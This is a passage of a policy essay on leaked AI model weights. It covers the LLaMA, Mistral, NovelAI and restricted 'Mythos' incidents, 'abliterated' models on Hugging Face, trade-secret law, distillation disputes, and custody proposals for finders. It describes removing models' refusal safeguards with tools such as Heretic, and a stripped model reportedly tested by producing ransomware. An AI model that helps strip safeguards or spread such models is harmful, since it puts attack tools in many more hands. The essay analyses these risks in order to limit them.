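Much of this was useful research, and none of it was sinister. But someone who publishes a compressed version of a leaked model, or an easy way to run it, may create many more users than someone who shares another copy of the original.

After Meta's LLaMA leaked, Jeffrey Ladish, who later helped write the proposal for secure auditing rooms, predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" (The Verge, *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, 2023). Nobody seems to have traced a wave of fraud to LLaMA. That is weak evidence that none occurred, because Meta couldn't see how people used private copies, and a phishing email doesn't normally show which model wrote it.

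After the leak, Meta said it would continue its open research, according to *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023). In July 2023 it published Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed most companies to use it commercially, and Llama 3 followed in April 2024. It is unclear whether the leak influenced these decisions. The releases made the leaked copies nearly irrelevant, since people could now get a better model legally. A developer can solve the problem this way only if it is happy for everyone to have the better model.

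### Mistral, 2024, and NovelAI, 2022

A Mistral model leaked in January 2024, first appearing on Hugging Face as "miqu" before somebody linked to it on 4chan. Users found that it matched or beat Mistral's best open-weight model in most tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Some suspected that Mistral had leaked it for publicity.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak within days. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes his explanation that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had built on Llama 2. Mensch doesn't seem to have demanded its removal. He apparently suggested on the model's Hugging Face page that the uploader *Might consider attribution*, which is now the title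 of a long argument there about whether companies should keep models closed.

Confirming the leak quickly was sensible, because users learned what the file was and that it wasn't Mistral's latest work. (A watermark can also help trace a leak if each customer's copy has a different one, though it isn't clear that Mistral found the customer this way.) Mensch could be relaxed because the model was old and would soon be out of date. In another thread on the same page, *Ethical issue(s)*, a user argued that removing the model would be futile because people already had it, but also celebrated the leak as a victory for open access. People who call restraint pointless may be right, but they may also simply want the model, which is a reason to check whether removal would achieve anything.

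The NovelAI leak raised a harder question about toolmakers. In October 2022 someone broke into the systems of NovelAI, which sells a service that writes stories and generates images, and its source code and image models spread online. The leaked files included hypernetworks, small add-on networks that change an image model's style. The developer AUTOMATIC1111 then added support for hypernetworks to his popular free program for running Stable Diffusion, an open image model from Stability AI, so the leaked files worked in his program.

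According to a Chinese community guide at novelai.dev, Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, accused AUTOMATIC1111 of stealing code, and AUTOMATIC1111 denied it. By 13 October the Stable Diffusion forum on Reddit had dropped his program from its pinned guide. Drennan's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque* includes forum members' questions about why he had been banned from the Discord chat server and why NovelAI had used his code. Analytics India Magazine reports that his code was open source and older than NovelAI's, so NovelAI may have copied from him.

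The quarrel mixed up two complaints. Comparing the two programs can settle whether someone copied code, but whether a tool should support leaked weights is a matter of community rules, and there were no clear ones. Hypernetworks are a general technique, and from 11 October users could train their own in the program, so the feature had a legitimate purpose. That day's update is harder to defend because it added a setting that, at one particular value, brought the program's pictures close to those of NovelAI's paid service. A workable rule would let toolmakers support general techniques but bar features or instructions meant for a leaked file.

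Links to the leaked models were failing by 19 October, and the guide asked readers who could spare the capacity to share backups. Removals therefore had some effect, but users responded by making more copies.

### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations because it was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A small group of outsiders gained access the same day, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The group used a private Discord channel to collect information about unreleased models, and it reached this one through an Anthropic vendor's systems.

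*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's past habits, which it had learned about from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training company. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used the model regularly for two weeks, then showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration. It still had access when the story appeared on 21 April. The members said they were curious, and Bloomberg reported that they hadn't used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that the access extended beyond the vendor's systems.

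These people had gone looking for a model they knew was restricted. But someone who found the address by accident would face the same choices, most of which the group handled badly.

They ran the model repeatedly, when a single reply would have shown that the address worked. There is no report that they told Anthropic or the vendor, either of which could have closed the gap at once. Anyone else who guessed the address during those two weeks could have used the model too. They behaved somewhat better after going to Bloomberg, since the public learned about the weakness and the group doesn't seem to have published the address. But the demonstration was another unauthorised use, and Bloomberg could instead have given Anthropic the screenshots and asked it to check.

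The group's good intentions are a poor defence. Outsiders know about those intentions mainly from the group itself, and its members could have changed their minds at any time. Even a harmless experiment might have produced working attack code that somebody then saved on an ordinary laptop.

Anthropic was still in a much better position than Meta had been in 2023, because an operator can revoke access but can't take back copied weights. The operator may also be able to see from its logs what the intruders asked for. But revoking access doesn't retrieve what the model has already written. If the operator learns from the logs that the intruders found a flaw in someone's software, it needs to warn the software's maker as well as lock the intruders out.

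David Lindner, a security executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also said China must already have got in, but he was guessing from how easily the Discord group had done so.

### What the hosting sites remove

Hugging Face's rules prohibit "Content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Both clauses appear in *Hugging Face Content Policy*, in ConductAtlas' archive of companies' terms. It is difficult to decide what a model is designed for, because a model that never refuses will answer questions about both ransomware and medicine.

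In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. The common label "abliterated" means that someone has disabled the part of the model that produces refusals. In early October Hugging Face took down one such model, a version of GLM-5.3 with "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name.

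Another stripped GLM-5.3 from the same uploader stayed up in November, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A version from a different uploader, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", also stayed up. Its makers claimed they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed only the first model. It should probably have removed the ransomware model too, given the policy's wording. But if a host judges models only by their descriptions, uploaders will learn to write blander descriptions, so the host also needs to test some models.

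GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* ban content that directly supports unlawful attacks already causing technical harm, but make an exception for material that had a legitimate use before the abuse. This approach protects researchers who publish attack code for others to study, but it works poorly for dangerous weights because people may have thousands of copies by the time an attack begins.

None of these clauses covers a model simply because it leaked. The usual remedy is an intellectual property complaint, which Meta used. If the uploader files a valid objection, Hugging Face gives the complainant 14 US business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since a training program produced the numbers. A finder who recognises a leaked model can't file this kind of complaint because they don't own the model, but they can report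 it to the host and tell the developer. Hosts could help by promising to suspend downloads whenever a developer or public body gives good evidence that a file is an unreleased model.

They should also avoid announcing removals in advance. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai said it would ban models made to imitate real people, and gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Users organised an archive and moved the models to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports.

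### Whether restraint still helps

One argument for giving up is that if a host removes a modified model, that may delay a determined attacker by only ten minutes. According to the law firm Akerman, a Financial Times journalist removed the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without special hardware. The journalist used Heretic, a free tool. Its creator reports that people have made over 3,500 modified models with it, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Peter Garraghan, whose company tests AI systems, as saying that every open-weight model has an abliterated version, meaning one with its safeguards removed.

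Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that criminals can strip a model themselves. He told Stokel-Walker that handing stripped models to everyone is still a different matter. Many people who would click on a download won't learn to use Heretic or search for a torrent. If removals prevented even a tenth of those 13 million downloads, there would be 1.3 million fewer. (Many downloads come from people who do no harm, and one person can account for several.)

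How much one more copy matters also depends on the kind of harm. Suppose that n people have a model and that each independently has a probability p of misusing it. For a single catastrophe, such as the release of an engineered virus, an additional holder changes the outcome only if that person misuses the model and none of the others do. The added risk is therefore p(1 − p)ⁿ. For harm that accumulates, such as fraud or ransomware, the expected number of people misusing the model rises by p however many already have it. With p at 1%, the figures are:

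| People who already have the model | Added chance of a single catastrophe | Added number of misusers, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.37% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | less than 0.0001% | 0.01 |

"Everyone has it already" is a reasonable argument about a harm that only needs to happen once, provided that everyone really does have it. It is a poor argument about fraud, because each new fraudster harms more people, however many fraudsters there already are.

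Fewer copies can also delay a catastrophe. If each holder has a steady chance of about one in a thousand per month of causing one, the average wait for the first is ten months with 100 holders and one month with 1,000. Defenders can use the extra nine months to repair software or prepare a treatment. Limiting copies helps little if nobody is working on a defence, or if the few people most likely to cause the catastrophe already have copies.

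Woodward acknowledges that stripped models also help security professionals investigate flaws, and Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, claims that most demand comes from legitimate research. 何 (2026) reports both views in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, and that of Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, who doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research laid the groundwork for abliteration, would like researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly all their limits.

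### The industry's case for open weights

Technology companies made a much broader case for openness in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter dated 24 July 2026. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August. Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI was among the later signatories, but Anthropic did not sign.

The signatories argue that open weights let small companies, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without paying to train their own. Customers can keep their data on their own machines and aren't tied to one supplier, while competition lowers prices. Outsiders can examine a model's behaviour, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, and defenders get tools comparable to those that attackers use. The signatories also point out that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders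 can't detect. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

These benefits are real, though many of the signatories also make money from open models or from the chips and servers that run them. Dario Amodei, replying for Anthropic, called open models without dangerous abilities a public good and opposed banning open weights as a category. But he doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

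The letter defends developers who choose to publish their models, not people who spread leaked ones. A developer planning a release can test the model first and hold it back if the tests go badly, but a leak skips that step. Companies also can't safely build products on a leaked model, because its owner may demand its removal at any time.

The argument about defenders partly applies to leaks, since defenders may need to study a model that attackers already have. The developer can give defenders supervised access on its own servers without adding another public copy.

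### What each party can still do

The developer should announce which model has leaked as soon as doing so won't help people find it, and should send hosts the file's hash so they can block identical uploads. Hosts should also compare weights or check the architecture of suspicious files to catch compressed versions. A developer that gave the model to partners can check how each one stores it and suspend any partner that can't account for its copy.

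Companies that rent out processors or sell access to models have more influence over the largest models, because few people can run those on their own hardware. If the main cloud companies refuse to run such a model, many people who have a copy won't be able to use it. Refusing mostly stops amateurs, since a customer could hide which model they are running, and a state or a rich criminal group can buy its own hardware.

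Somebody who has already downloaded a leaked model can stop sharing it, delete it or put it into custody, and tell the developer where it came from. They should be especially reluctant to compress it, remove its refusals or write an easy installer, because each of those makes the model usable by people who couldn't have used the original.

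## When the finder is a competitor

A rival AI company that finds a leaked model already has the servers to run it and staff who know how to get the most out of it. It could study how the developer solved problems its own researchers are stuck on, or copy some of the model's abilities by distillation. Few people will believe the company if it says it didn't examine the model. Its staff's expertise also makes it the finder best able to judge whether the model is dangerous.

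Even static inspection, which is harmless for most finders, shows a competitor how the model is designed, and an engineer who has read the header and configuration file can't forget that on request. A competitor should therefore inspect less than other finders. It can compute the file's hash, ask the suspected developer whether the hash matches, and leave the contents unread.

A competitor may also get the file without trying to. A job applicant may bring it as a work sample, or a supplier that serves two laboratories may send it to the wrong one. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services while developing their own, so an engineer at one of them could come across a competitor's weights at work.

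### An illustration of the incentives

Suppose a company finds a rival's unreleased model. (All the figures in this example are invented, and the unit could be millions of dollars.) If the company studies the model in secret, it gains G = 100. Somebody discovers this with probability q, and the fines, damages and lost customers then cost it L = 400. If it reports the find, it gains R = 10 in goodwill. Secret use is worth G − qL on average and reporting is worth R, so reporting is better when

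q > (G − R) / L = (100 − 10) / 400 = 22.5%

Now suppose that another competitor may have the file too and will use it with probability r = 0.5. If it does, the first company falls behind and loses D = 100, unless it has used the model itself. Reporting is then worth only R − rD, and the threshold rises:

q > (G − R + rD) / L = (100 − 10 + 50) / 400 = 35%

This is a small version of the race Turchin expected among the recipients of an alien program. The threshold varies a good deal with the assumptions.

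| Change to the second calculation | Reporting is better if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|
| none | 35% |
| the other competitor is certain to use the model | 47.5% |
| reporting cuts the chance that the other competitor uses it to 10% | 25% |
| using the model averts only half of the loss | 29% |
| the penalty doubles to 800 | 17.5% |
| the penalty falls to 100 | no chance is high enough |

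The size of the penalty matters most. If it is smaller than the extra gain from cheating, a company that cares only about money will cheat even when it is certain to be caught. The increase from 22.5% to 35% depends on the doubtful assumption that only the model's use would avert the loss. A prompt report might help the police stop the other competitor, or the developer might release a better model and make the leaked one worthless. The calculation also leaves out harm to the public, which a regulator should consider even if a company might ignore it.

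The chance of discovery rises with the number of people who know. If each has an independent 2% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one does so passes the first threshold at 13 people and the second at 22. A serious research project on a stolen model would need about that many people, so it would be hard to hide. One engineer who looks at the file for an evening is much less likely to be caught.

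A company's best choice also depends on what it expects its competitors to do. If the chance of discovery is 30%, reporting is better as long as the company thinks its competitor is less than 30% likely to cheat. Two companies that trust each other would then both report, while two otherwise identical companies that don't would both cheat. An agreement made in advance can therefore change what companies do without changing the penalties.

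### What a recipient risks under US law

United States law allows large penalties for trade-secret theft. It protects programs and technical information in any form if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep them secret and their secrecy has economic value. The weights of an unreleased model should qualify unless the developer was careless with them. A model that anyone can download from a file-sharing site may lose this protection because it is no longer secret.

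The criminal provisions are in chapter 90 of title 18 of the US Code, which WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency, reproduces in full. Receiving, buying or possessing a trade secret is a crime if the recipient knows that somebody stole it or obtained it without authorisation, intends to use it for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and intends or knows that this will injure the owner. A company that keeps the file to learn from it probably has this intention, but one that seals the file and telephones the developer does not.

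An individual can go to prison for up to ten years. An organisation can be fined up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater, and that value includes the research costs it avoided. If a stolen model saved a company $300 million in development costs, the fine could reach $900 million. For someone who intends or knows that the offence will benefit a foreign government, the maximum sentence rises to 15 years, and the $5 million figure for organisations rises to $10 million. The chapter also applies to conduct abroad if the offender is American or if any act furthering the offence took place in the United States.

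The owner can also sue for misappropriation of a trade secret. Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), acquiring a secret counts as misappropriation only if the recipient knows or has reason to know that someone used improper means, such as theft, bribery or misrepresentation. So a laboratory doesn't misappropriate weights by opening a package from a careless supplier, but it does if it uses or discloses them after it has reason to know that they are a trade secret and that it got them by accident or mistake.

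An exception protects someone who "materially" changed position before learning this, which might cover a company that had already built a product around the file in good faith. The exception applies only to accidents and mistakes. If the company has reason to know that the file came from a thief, any further use is misappropriation, however much it has spent.

A court can order the company to stop using the secret, and can award the owner its losses plus any profit the company made from the secret that isn't already counted in those losses. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount on top. The order could cost the company the most, since it might keep a product off the market. These are maximums, and the owner first has to discover the misappropriation and prove it, but the invented penalty of four times the gain is plausible.

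The immunity for confidential reports to officials and lawyers covers "an individual", so it protects an employee who hands over evidence more clearly than it protects the company. This is one reason to ask a lawyer before moving the file anywhere.

### The European rule

EU law has much the same effect. Using a trade secret is unlawful if the recipient knew or should have known that it came, directly or through others, from somebody who was disclosing it unlawfully. Making or selling goods that significantly benefit from the secret is unlawful under the same condition. It isn't settled whether this covers a model distilled from a stolen one, but the stolen model's developer would certainly argue that it does.

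The EU rules have no separate clause on accidents. They are more lenient with a company that obtained a secret in good faith and only later learned where it came from. In suitable cases, it can pay compensation of up to what a licence would have cost instead of having to stop using the secret. The rules also protect people who reveal misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. The American chapter has no equally broad exception.

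### How Pepsi handled an offer of Coca-Cola's secrets

On 8 May 2006 a man calling himself Dirk wrote to a senior vice-president at Pepsi in an official Coca-Cola envelope. He claimed to be a high-level Coca-Cola employee and offered the highest bidder confidential details of the company's marketing plans for the next four years. Pepsi faxed the letter to Coca-Cola on 19 May, according to *United States of America versus Joya Williams* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, 2008).

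Coca-Cola's security staff met the FBI on 24 May, and the next day an FBI agent posing as Pepsi's buyer telephoned Dirk. Dirk's real name was Ibrahim Dimson, and his source was Joya Williams, an executive assistant at Coca-Cola's headquarters. Cameras above her desk recorded her putting documents and a product sample in her bag. The agent gave Dimson $30,000 in a Girl Scout cookie box at Atlanta airport, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Finds Former Coke Employee Guilty in Conspiracy* (2007). The FBI arrested Dimson, Williams and a go-between on 5 July, the day Dimson expected to sell everything else for $1.5 million. Williams got eight years in prison and Dimson five.

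Williams had told her partners that this sort of thing happened all the time in corporate America and that Pepsi would be interested. A Pepsi spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2006) that competition "must be fair and legal". The prosecutor partly credited Pepsi for the convictions.

An AI company that gets a similar offer could do what Pepsi did. Pepsi left it to the owner and the FBI to check whether the offer was genuine, and didn't ask for a sample itself. It also kept the original letter, which later went to the FBI. Reporting the offer privately made the undercover operation possible, since a public announcement would have warned Dimson.

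The case is weaker evidence about how a laboratory would behave if it already had a competitor's weights. Pepsi had only an offer, and Coca-Cola's marketing plans would probably have been worth much less to it than a frontier model would be to a laboratory. Pepsi would also have been likely to get caught if it had accepted, because three strangers would have known about the deal. Pepsi's honesty alone wouldn't have protected Coca-Cola for long. Dimson warned the undercover agent that he might have to "look towards another entity" if Pepsi wasn't serious.

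### Neutral custody

A competitor needs stricter custody rules than other finders, because its own staff are the most likely to misuse the file. No AI companies seem to have published an agreement about this. The arrangement here is a proposal, based partly on the American law for seizing stolen trade secrets.

That law lets a judge order a surprise seizure in extraordinary circumstances. The court then holds the material, and neither side may access or copy it without the court's permission before a hearing, which is normally held within seven days. Until the hearing, the court must keep any storage device off the internet unless both sides consent. It can appoint a special master, a neutral person who separates the stolen material from everything else, and allow a technical expert with no connection to the owner to take part in the seizure. Either side can ask for the material to be encrypted.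 A judge can't use this power against an innocent finder, because it applies only to someone who used improper means to get the material or conspired to. But two companies could agree to the same terms.

The competitor's outside lawyers can take the drive on the first day, since they are easy to reach and have a duty of confidentiality. But the competitor pays them, so they aren't neutral. Within a few days the drive should go to a holder both companies accept, such as an escrow firm (a business that holds property for two parties) or a public AI institute. The developer should keep the encryption key so that the new holder can't run the model either.

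Anyone who examined the file should stay off related work for a fixed period, perhaps a year or until the developer releases the model, whichever comes first. Someone who saw only the file name doesn't need to change projects. The company shouldn't cut the pay or prospects of people who admit to looking, or nobody will admit it.

The period before the drive was sealed is the hardest to account for, because even a perfect log of the safe wouldn't show whether somebody had copied the file earlier. The company should keep its records of network traffic, file transfers and GPU jobs from the moment the file arrived, and let an outside auditor read them. The developer shouldn't read them, because they would show what its competitor is working on. A dishonest company could still hide a copy or give a GPU job a misleading name.

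An auditor could also compare the weights of the company's next model with the developer's, which would probably expose fine-tuning but not distillation.

Companies should make these promises to each other before anyone finds anything, while none of them knows whether it will be the finder or the developer. Each would promise to report a find within a day, open nothing and accept an audit. In return, the developer would promise not to sue over an honest find. If the agreement makes each company think the others are less likely to cheat, they all have less to lose by being honest.

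### What competition law lets rivals share

Neither American antitrust law nor Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union stops a company from telling a competitor that it has found the competitor's file. Company lawyers may object that competitors aren't supposed to make private agreements. American law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 bans agreements that restrict competition, with an exception for those whose benefits consumers share.

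In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further and exempted such sharing from antitrust law when companies do it for security purposes. But the act has an expiry date, and Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in late 2025, so companies shouldn't assume it is in force.

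A competitor can normally share the hash, the time and place of the find, the thief's methods and the names of products at risk. It shouldn't add release dates, prices, customer lists or training plans, which would help companies coordinate their business and don't help anyone deal with a leak. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange security information, but a member that finds another's model should tell the developer before the group. Sharing the model's technical details with the group could unlawfully disclose a trade secret.

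Joint refusals carry more risk, because if the main cloud companies agree not to run a particular open-weight model, its developer may call that a boycott by competitors. Instead, each company can make its own decision, or a public body with legal power can order them all to stop. An agreement to leave found models switched off is much easier to defend, because using a competitor's stolen secret is already unlawful.

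### The distillation disputes

How companies treat models they can access legally, or nearly so, gives some idea of how they would treat one they found. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity the same month, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long-running debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

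In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba, calling that campaign the largest it knew of. Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment when the state-run Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as calling the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

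That July, the White House also accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build Kimi K3. China replied that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Researchers outside the two companies complained that nobody had produced evidence, and some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

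Anthropic gave more detail in September in its threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It alleged that Moonshot had secretly forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude, shown them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and used the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot supposedly sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, which is only five or six requests per account per day, about what an ordinary customer might send. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which faced similar accusations, didn't respond.

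If the allegation is true, Anthropic also accidentally received other people's secrets. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* describes a request from a user whom Anthropic thought was probably connected with the Chinese military. The user asked whether a person tracked by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Other traffic contained working credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic then had to decide whom to tell about what it had received.

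China's Commerce Ministry had already replied on 9 September to the similar warning from US security agencies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic says it has used it to improve its own models. But the complaint is mainly about false accounts and hidden customers, and calling the technique neutral doesn't address that.

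The accusers also have a credibility problem because they compete with the companies they accuse, profit if customers distrust Chinese models, and haven't published the account records that would let outsiders check their claims. OpenAI said on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked its core to people at Moonshot. A month later, anonymous sources claimed that Moonshot and DeepSeek had trained new models on GPT-6 Astra's answers. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that this claim is unverified, that similar answers don't prove copying, and that Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation.

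American laboratories trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, often without permission. Just Security responds that copyright owners can sue those laboratories in US courts, whereas the Chinese laboratories used fraudulent accounts and are beyond those courts' reach. The legal distinction is fair, but copyright cases can take years, so it won't satisfy writers who are still waiting for a ruling.

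The law on distillation is less clear than the law on stolen weights. A court would have to decide whether a model's answers are trade secrets, since the company sells them to the public. A competitor can lawfully learn a secret through reverse engineering but not through misrepresentation, so using false accounts to get the answers may matter more than training on them. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that buying other people's conversations with a model is even harder to stop. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought such conversations.

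Just Security describes the benefit of distillation as high and the expected cost as close to zero. In the invented example, a penalty of only 50 would put the threshold at (100 − 10)/50, or 180%, so a company would carry on even if it were caught every time. Just Security therefore proposes that the US government put the laboratories on an export blacklist first and move to heavier sanctions if they don't stop. That would raise the penalty, but it would also invite retaliation, and governments would be acting on evidence that the public can't see.

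None of this shows that a Chinese laboratory would run stolen weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that all seven laboratories Anthropic named had targeted Anthropic's generally available models, not the restricted Mythos. But the disputes suggest that a ban in a company's terms of service has little force against competitors in another country, so a promise about found models would need an auditor and a real penalty.

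### When the rivals are states

Governments have long studied each other's lost equipment. In September 1976 a Soviet pilot defected to Japan in a MiG-25, then one of the world's fastest fighters. American and Japanese experts took the aircraft apart and learned its secrets before Japan returned it to the Soviet Union in crates about two months later.

A state that finds a rival's AI model would be tempted to do the same, and the law would hardly restrain it. The American trade-secret chapter doesn't prohibit otherwise lawful activity by US government bodies, and no court can effectively fine a foreign intelligence agency. The possible loss from falling behind, D in the example, is also much greater for a state, at least in the minds of its officials.

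A government may stop a company from handling a competitor's model responsibly. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese laboratory that wanted to seal an American model might have to hand it over. An American laboratory with a Chinese model could come under similar pressure. A custodian in a third country would help only if the model got there before either government heard about it.

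After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the US announced on September 25 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, Axios reported. China's statement the next day referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Two weeks earlier, China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over distillation. The channel is so far a political commitment, and there seems to be no public rule on whether a stolen or found model counts as an incident.

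A finder should notify the model's likely owner even if the two are competitors, because a short message could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American officials find a Chinese model on a server in Virginia, they could send its hash to Beijing, say when they found the model, and state that they have not run it. China could then confirm that the model is its own and warn of any known danger, such as a tendency to attack other systems.

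China still couldn't check whether anyone had run the model, and might suspect that the Americans had stolen it themselves. If China confirmed the hash, the Americans would also learn that the file is genuine. A state might therefore prefer to say nothing when the model is valuable but not especially dangerous. The channel is most likely to work for a model that threatens both countries, such as one that is spreading by itself, because each would want the other to stop it.

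Sanctions could make it harder to report a leaked model to its owner or return it. Blacklisting a Chinese laboratory would require exporters to get a licence before sending it almost anything, which might include a copy of its own model. Just Security's plan has an exception for talks about AI safety and risk. The exception should expressly cover reports of leaked models.

### Whether a competitor may run the model to warn others

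One argument for letting a competitor run the model is speed. Suppose criminals are already using a leaked model to break into hospitals, the developer isn't answering, and the national AI institute needs two weeks to find the hardware. A rival laboratory could have the model running the same afternoon, and by evening it might identify the flaw the model exploits. Its engineers are also less likely than an amateur to conclude wrongly that the model is harmless. A ban would stop only honest competitors, and the hospitals would remain exposed for longer.

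But a competitor can say that almost any test is meant to warn the world. It gains from running the model whatever the result, so it will tend to overestimate the emergency even if everyone involved is honest. If several competitors have the file, the one that sees the greatest emergency will run it first, for the reason Bostrom and colleagues give. Outsiders would also discount a laboratory's warning about its main competitor's model, because it would sound like advertising and the laboratory couldn't publish the proof without spreading the danger.

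European law is more favourable to the first answer than US law is. A company in the EU could argue that it used the secret to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. That argument would be weak if the developer was the victim of a theft and had done nothing wrong, and weaker still if the company's own products later improved.

The second answer is better when the competitor would be deciding alone. The first answer is attractive mostly because of the competitor's hardware and skill, and the competitor can lend both without controlling the test. A public institute could borrow a server, disconnect it from every network and run the model there, with the competitor's engineers advising on how to draw out its abilities. The institute would keep the results and the server's drives, and would decide whom to warn. The engineers would stay off related work afterwards, like anyone else who had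 seen the file.

If no institute will take the case, the competitor can ask another public body, such as the national cybersecurity agency, for written permission to run a limited test with an outside observer present. While it waits, it can give the hospitals' defenders the evidence it already has and help them study the attacks from their own logs, which doesn't require running the model.
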